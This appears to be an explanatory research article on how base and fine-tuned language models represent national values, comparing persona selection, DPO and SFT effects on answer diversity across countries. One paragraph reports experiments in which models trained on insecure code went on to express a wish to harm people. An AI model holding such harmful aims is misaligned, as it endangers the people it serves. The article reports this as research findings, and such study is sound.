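As a check, the researchers added these lists to the original questions, which raised Llama's accuracy from 48% to 55%. They then measured how many of one culture's distinctive items also appeared in the lists for another. Chinese items often appeared in South Korea's lists, and Iranian items in Azerbaijan's.

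There was less overlap for Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, but Yu and colleagues don't consider this a good sign, because the models produced few distinctive items for these places and so had little to mix up. The models also answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly about cultures whose main language has little online text. When Llama and Aya Expanse answered questions about these cultures incorrectly, they showed no significant preference for answers from better-documented or neighbouring cultures.

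The study's three models were all tuned and had seven or eight billion parameters. Their cultural knowledge probably comes mostly from pretraining, because post-training data seems to contain much less about particular cultures, but confirming this would require running the same test on the base versions. The test also covers facts about things such as games and holiday destinations, which a model can know without being able to speak as someone from the place.

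### Text by a group and text about it

People rarely state their nationality when writing for others who share it. A Nigerian who complains about fuel prices on a local forum has no reason to begin with "As a Nigerian". The words "Nigerians believe" are more likely to appear in a foreign newspaper, a travel guide or an essay by an emigrant. If a prompt names a group, a base model may therefore draw more on writing about the group than on writing by its members.

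Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities in the United States. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers checked which set the models' answers resembled more. All four models were tuned, including GPT-4.

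Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each group on the question of what it is like to have a certain identity in America, using six measures on each of four models. The models' replies were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. They suggest that White Americans seldom mention being White, so text that uses the label often comes from others. Other people often discuss the other two groups. One model, replying about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

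For some groups, prompting with a name worked better than prompting with an identity label. Replies to a prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre were often closer to what Black men wrote about themselves than replies to a prompt with the label "Black man". This is probably because authors' names often appear next to what they write.

This argument should apply to base models too, since the problem lies in how the training text labels people. It should also apply to countries, though the study didn't test that. Base models may have an advantage, because a researcher can start a document the way a member of the group would, with a local name or the opening of a letter to a local newspaper, without mentioning the nationality.

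Wang and colleagues also found that the models make members of a group sound too similar. Across 100 replies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature, which makes token choice more random, produced nonsense before the replies became as varied as people's. The researchers blame the training objective, which they think rewards the most likely answer over a range of answers.

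That explanation is doubtful for base models. Suppose 60% of people say "yes" and 40% say "no", and a model gives "yes" a probability p. Its average loss in pretraining is

loss = −0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

If 60% of the training text on a question takes the majority view, a model's expected loss is lowest, at 0.67, when it gives that view a probability of exactly 0.6. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 1.85. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to match the spread of views in its training text rather than be too sure of the majority view. A base model can still understate the variety within a group if the text already does, or if it can't tell the group's members apart. But the severe narrowing in chatbots is more likely to come from post-training, as the comparisons of base and tuned models also suggest.

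### Who is likely to be missing

Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet, and they also point to cultures that pass on their traditions orally. Other people may be missing from the training data even though their country is well documented. A model trained on a lot of writing by young graduates in Lagos may have learned little about elderly farmers in northern Nigeria, and what it learned may come mainly from aid reports.

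A model can match a population's survey answers without containing a persona for that population. Liu, Kaneko and Chu ranked 66 countries and territories by how closely a tuned Olmo model's answers matched those of the people living there. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that spread its answers evenly would match them well regardless of what it knew about Mongolia.

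The pattern of errors is more informative. A model that treats Azerbaijanis as Iranians will make errors that lean towards Iranian answers, while a model that has learned nothing about either group will make scattered errors. Another check is whether adding a person's age and religion improves the model's predictions in Ethiopia about as much as it improves an ideal predictor's, as it should. If these details help in Germany but not in Ethiopia, the model probably has a single stereotype of Ethiopians, or none.

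To test whether a model lacks a persona for a group or has one that the group's name doesn't elicit, a researcher could replace the name with a page of writing or transcribed speech by a member of the group. If the model's predictions on questions unrelated to the page then improve a lot, it had a usable persona that the name didn't elicit. The page also reveals information about its author, so the researcher would need to compare the improvement with that from similar pages by members of a well-documented group.

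All these checks need reliable data from the people in question. A national survey of 1,500 people will include about 30 members of a minority that makes up 2% of the population. That is too few to measure precisely how much their views vary, let alone how their answers to different questions correlate.

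## Can fine-tuning only select what is already there?

Small fine-tuning datasets seem to work mostly by drawing out what a base model has already learned, but this doesn't make the base model's range a hard limit on what a country can get from it. In experiments with national values, the tuning methods themselves lost much of the variety between and within countries, so the results are weak evidence of how much variety the base models could have supported.

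### The argument and its limit

The claim that a country can only get what a foreign base already contains rests on two premises:

- A base model is a mixture of personas, each with its own answers.
- Fine-tuning mainly changes the personas' weights and leaves their answers alone.

If both are true, the tuned model's answer to any question is a weighted average of the personas' answers, so it can't fall outside the range of those answers.

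By changing the weights on the three personas that call divorce justifiable 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, fine-tuning could put the model anywhere between 20% and 80%. But if the base model has learned the most conservative persona wrongly, so that it says "yes" 45% of the time instead of 20%, the model can't go below 45% even with all the weight on that persona. If the country's people say "yes" 20% of the time, the tuned model will be at least 25 points off, however many examples the developer adds.

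On a single question, the limit would rarely matter, because any large model's training data includes writers who reject divorce outright. If a fourth persona never says "yes", giving it a weight of 5/9 and the faulty persona 4/9 produces exactly 20%. The average is then right, but the simulated population consists of absolute opponents and people who are almost evenly split, and the real population may be very different.

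The limit is stricter when a mixture has to match answers to several questions at once. Suppose the three original personas call religion very important 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. Each persona's figures for divorce and religion add up to 100%, so the figures for any mixture do too. No mixture can therefore match a country where 30% accept divorce and 30% call religion very important, even though 30% is within the range on each question.

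The second premise can't be literally true. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, and enough training on "no" answers will push the probability of "yes" on that question close to zero, whatever the personas were like. So the limit can only apply to questions the training examples don't cover. Those questions matter a great deal, because a developer can write examples about divorce but not about everything that millions of users will ask.

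### How a few examples could select a persona

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues explains how examples on one subject could affect answers on another. It states that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. In terms of the mixture, this resembles Bayes' rule:

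new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × P(training answers | c)

With the original weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, five "no" answers about divorce raise the conservative persona's weight from 0.1 to 0.84. The probability of accepting divorce falls from 68% to 25%. The probability of calling religion very important rises from 32% to 75%, although none of the examples mentioned religion.

Something like this happens with other traits. Marks and colleagues describe models that expressed a wish to harm people after being trained to write insecure code. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. Training on the same insecure code did not have the broader effect when the prompts explicitly asked for it, presumably because writing such code on request reveals little about a person's character. *Where Do LLM Values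 Come From?* reports that three datasets known to cause such misbehaviour, on finance, medicine and sport, gave a Llama model similar value rankings despite their different subjects.

None of these experiments involved nationality. If nationality works the same way, a modest set of Indonesian examples could bring out a whole Indonesian persona, including any stereotypes the base model associates with it.

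### Small datasets and small changes

The usual evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a base model needs little or no training to become a usable assistant. The LIMA experiment used 1,000 examples. Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a carefully designed prompt and no training. They also checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token in tuned models' answers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that tuning mostly shifted stylistic tokens.

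Counting the tokens that fine-tuning changes is a poor way to measure changes in values. In a 100-word answer about divorce, replacing "acceptable" with "wrong" changes one word and reverses the position. The base model's predictions also depend on what the tuned model has already written. Once an answer has begun "Divorce is wrong", the base model will probably predict most of the same tokens in the argument that follows, even if it would rarely have begun that way itself.

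*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives the hypothesis a more precise form. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a certain score with that model's help:

C(task at score δ | model) = shortest program that scores at least δ using the model

Any fine-tuning data, extra parameters or prompt text that the program needs counts towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex on their own have short programs once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that work. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following.

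This definition also accommodates the main objection to the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) argued that if the knowledge were already in the base model, performance should level off after a little tuning, but on many tasks it keeps improving with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that base models needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, and that much shorter programs reached the same scores after post-training.

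For cultural values, though, 151 kilobytes is a lot. Ryan and colleagues compared seven countries using 245 survey questions. If each question had four options, three percentages per question would describe a country's answers completely. At seven bits per percentage, that comes to about 5,100 bits, or less than a kilobyte, so the program has room for the survey results of more than 200 countries. Mathematical ability doesn't fit in 151 kilobytes, so a program that short shows that most of the ability came from the base model. It doesn't show the same for a country's opinions, because they would fit in the program.

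Work on models' internals also supports selection, though less directly. The trait directions in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* survived post-training, and the researchers take this to mean that post-training only adjusts a trait's "volume". *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions were as easy to detect in the activations of base models as in those of tuned ones. In both cases, the tuned model kept something from pretraining, but neither study looked for things that tuning might have added.

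### Evidence that tuning does more than select

If tuning changed only the default weights on personas, a model given a fully specified persona should answer the same before and after tuning. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much mentioning each of 57 personal attributes changed a model's answers on three tasks. Across pairs of training stages, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model. In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 attribute-task combinations but weakened the effect of gender on all three tasks. Tuning therefore changes how strongly models express personas, and the change is uneven. The effects generally kept their direction, which suggests that tuning more often strengthens or weakens distinctions the base model already makes than reverses them.

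*Represented but misread* (November 2026) tested the hypothesis by intervening inside models at different stages of training. It concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text, but not for the model as a whole. Post-training changed weights in the early layers and altered how the model used the text to answer a question, which affected the quality of its judgments. In Gemma 3 and the OLMo 3 Think model, less information reached the point where the model gives its answer. A tuned model can therefore do badly on a country even though it still contains the base model's information about that country.

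Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, compared prompting with training in base and tuned models. They chose 15 values, such as empathy, honesty and justice, and collected existing preference pairs in which only one response expressed the value. They then trained each model to prefer that response, using DPO, and had it write about political issues. This is how often the writing expressed the target value, on average:

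| Model | Unchanged | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Mistral base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| OLMo-2 base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 after SFT | 3.0% | 33.8% | 4.1% | 38.2% |

Prompting alone barely elicited these values from the base models, but a failed prompt is weak evidence that a persona is missing. The prompt was an instruction, which base models are not trained to follow, and training made it effective.

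Some values were also much easier to induce than others. Across all eight models, justice appeared in about half of the responses after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after training on 15,758. The models may already have had a strong tendency towards justice for training to draw on, or essays about political issues may offer more occasions to mention justice than to show curiosity.

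The clearest cases of new behaviour come from training on documents. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. It could already write German, but nothing in pretraining could have linked German to Pangolin. Documents about a population's values might correct a faulty cultural persona in the same way, though this experiment doesn't test that.

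The selection argument hardly applies to continued pretraining, which uses the same objective that taught the base model its personas. The comparison of Llama 2 with Swallow, its Japanese-trained descendant, suggests that continued pretraining can change at least a model's factual defaults. SFT seems to be a worse stage for adding knowledge. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites earlier research showing that forcing new knowledge into a model during SFT disrupts its consistency and makes it invent more facts.

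More local text does not guarantee local values, however. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier finding that regional models are often "fluent but foreign", meaning that they learn the language but still reflect American values.

### Tuning one model for each country

PLURAL is a dataset for training models on national values. Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 92 countries. They kept only questions about what people ought to do, and selected 100 people from each of 20 countries to match that country's population by sex, age and education. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into requests for advice, each paired with one response that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. In one example, an elderly Indian farmer asks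 whether to give up growing rice because of a drought. The preferred response advises him to switch crops for the good of the community.

The researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of five countries, with about 18,000 preference pairs per country. They tested the versions on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study that scored societies on nine cultural dimensions using surveys of middle managers. Another language model rated the responses on each dimension from 1 to 7. The error is the average gap between these ratings and the country's GLOBE scores.

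Tuning reduced the error in all five countries, from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%. People in India and Japan judged the tuned model's responses more typical of their country's values than the original's in over 70% of comparisons. In Brazil, the figure was 58%, which was not significantly better than chance.

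But the five tuned models were much more alike than the five countries. The average distance between two countries' GLOBE profiles was 0.494, and between two tuned models it was 0.089, or 18% as much. When the researchers instead used SFT on the preferred responses, the distance between models rose to 23% of the distance between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two. SFT used the same starting model and dataset, so neither could have limited the figure to 18%. The 18% mainly reflects the tuning method, as Agarwal and colleagues conclude.

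The 18% also suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with particular countries. India's error fell by 0.361, from 1.304 to 0.943. A version for another country that differed from the Indian version by the average of 0.089 would have an error of at most 1.032 against India, so it would achieve at least three quarters of that improvement without any Indian data. Perhaps all the versions learned to take sides, because the data was generated under instructions to avoid neutrality. Scoring every version against every country would show how much each one learned about its own country.

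There are other reasons not to treat the remaining gap as a limit of the base:

- The gains for India were larger with the full dataset (27.7%) than with 5,000 pairs (18.1%), so even more data might have helped further.
- The starting model was already an assistant. Scores for gender egalitarianism barely changed, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that existing safety training resisted the change.
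- The judge's ratings of written advice and the managers' survey scores may not use the scale in the same way, so even a perfect model might not keep 100% of the distance between countries.

### Why preference tuning favours the majority

DPO can make a majority view far more dominant than it is among people, even if the training pairs represent the population perfectly. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" and 40% "no", and each person's own answer is the preferred one in a pair. At the minimum of the DPO loss,

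new odds of "yes" = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

Here β is a setting that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Agarwal and colleagues used 0.1, so the odds would grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that started at 50% would end at 98%. With a β of 0.05, it would end above 99.9%. DPO training usually stops before it reaches the minimum of its loss, but it moves the model in that direction. The SFT loss is lowest at 60%, the real share.

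Ziaei took Tulu 3 after its DPO stage and fine-tuned it on 100,000 World Values Survey answers to 15 questions from people in 12 countries, using a β of 0.05. Each training pair contained a person's own answer, which was preferred, and an answer from someone who had responded differently. The model then simulated answers to six other questions.

Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, while the dispersion ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The distance from the human distributions also shrank, so the tuned model was better on average even though its answers varied less. The loss was very uneven:

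| Country | Accuracy | Dispersion ratio, ideal predictor | Dispersion ratio, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The model kept 11% of the spread among Nigerians, while an ideal predictor using only the persona descriptions would keep 31%. Against that fairer standard, the model understated the differences between Nigerians by about two thirds. It also misjudged Britons, overstating their differences by a factor of 2.5.

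The untuned Llama base's answers had ample spread in every country, so tuning must have caused the overall loss of spread. Sampling answers from the Tulu model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable answer, changed only 3.7% of its answers. Tuning had apparently concentrated nearly all the probability on a single answer each time, as the DPO formula would predict.

A reinforcement learning run on a smaller Qwen model is an even clearer example of how a method can remove variety. The reward for an answer was its share among people in that country divided by the share of the most common answer, so a model gets the highest reward by always giving the most common answer. In the 60/40 example, a model that always answers "yes" gets a reward of 1, while one that answers "yes" 60% of the time gets an average of 0.87. The dispersion ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

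DPO should have narrowed the spread for both Nigeria and Britain, so it doesn't explain why Nigeria lost so much more. Much of the base model's spread was probably noise, so the model may have learned few real distinctions among Nigerians for DPO to preserve. The gap between Western and other countries stayed small when Ziaei applied the same method to Qwen, which suggests the starting model matters too. The overall narrowing is therefore evidence about DPO, but the extra loss in Nigeria and Ethiopia could well be due to a weakness of the Llama base.

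Ziaei argues for such a weakness on other grounds. In an experiment called prior mixing, a program randomly took 95% of the answers from the tuned Tulu model and 5% from an untuned Qwen assistant. On the test data, the overall dispersion ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, but Nigeria's rose only from 0.13 to 0.36. Ziaei attributes the remaining shortfall to a deeper gap in how the model represents these populations. But replacing one answer in 20 could not have restored much of the spread, and Qwen's answers can't show how Llama represents these populations. In a smaller sample, taking half of the answers from Qwen brought the ratio to 0.98 but cut accuracy from 56.5% to 45.9%, so mixing can add spread without matching the answers to the right people.

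SFT can narrow answers too, despite its better objective. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six assistants on survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. The models then matched people better, but their diversity scores, already lower than people's, fell from at least 17.5 to below 11. The average number of different answers each model used per question also fell, from between two and three to fewer than two.

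If the models always gave their most probable answer, some of this narrowing would be unavoidable, because even a model that had perfectly learned a 60/40 split between "yes" and "no" would say "yes" every time. But that wouldn't explain their answers about trusting people of another nationality, where 54% of people chose "Trust somewhat" and nearly all the tuned models chose "Do not trust very much" every time. The models had learned the wrong answer, perhaps because it is a safe compromise between the extremes.

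Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can only use a narrow part of the network that pretraining has left free. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons most active on the survey questions before tuning were still among the most active afterwards. They acknowledge they haven't shown that this causes the loss of diversity. If it does, tuning builds a cruder mechanism alongside the base model's personas instead of selecting among them, and the base model might contain a much better Nigerian persona than the tuned model shows.

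### Opinions that tuning leaves alone

The evidence that comes closest to showing a lasting influence of the base model is from Ryan and colleagues, who ranked countries by sentence perplexity for each model. The rankings changed little between a base model and the assistants built on it. Llama 2 and its descendants had similar rankings, as did Mistral and its descendants.

Starling, one of the Mistral assistants, was tuned with a reward model, a separate model that scores responses during reinforcement learning. On average, the reward model rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States. For the 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking correlated at 0.926 with how favourably Americans viewed them. Yet Starling's ranking of countries had little in common with the reward model's and stayed close to Mistral's.

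Ryan and colleagues explain the stability by saying that questions about the merits of countries hardly came up during tuning, so tuning could not pass on the reward model's preferences. This doesn't mean that tuning couldn't have changed the assistants' views of countries, since the same assistants' survey answers did move towards American ones. Part of the stability may also come from how common the countries' names are, which tuning hardly affects.

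The finding still matters to a country that builds on a foreign base model. If the developers' fine-tuning examples deal with family, religion and work, the tuned model may keep the base model's opinions about neighbouring countries or historical disputes, because the examples didn't cover those topics.

### What a national developer could check

A developer should first check whether the company has released a true base version of the model. If it hasn't, the developer will be tuning an assistant and may have to overcome its existing post-training, as with gender egalitarianism in PLURAL.

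Prompts alone are a poor way to compare candidates, because base models often fail to follow them. A small trial of tuning is more informative. The developer could train each candidate on some of the questions from a national survey and test it on the rest, using answers from different people. Running the same trial for a well-documented country such as the United States would provide a comparison. The pattern of results would help to identify the problem:

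| Result of the trial | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The error on the test questions keeps falling as the developer adds examples | The model needs more data |
| SFT keeps the spread of answers but DPO loses it | The tuning method is at fault |
| Training questions improve but test questions don't, while both improve for the comparison country | The base has not learned how this population's views fit together |
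| Test questions improve only after further pretraining on local text | The base lacked the information, but the developer can add it |

The third result would be the most worrying, because the selection argument predicts it for a base with a faulty persona. Before rejecting the base, the developer should try the further pretraining in the last row, since fixing the weakness may be easier than avoiding it.

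The developer should also score the tuned model against several other countries. If tuning a model for Malaysia improves its match with Brazil almost as much as its match with Malaysia, the model has mostly learned a general change of style. Where the survey is large enough, the developer should test regions and minorities separately, because a model could match the national average by learning only the views of the largest group. The test should also include subjects that the tuning data never mention, where the base model's own opinions are most likely to survive.
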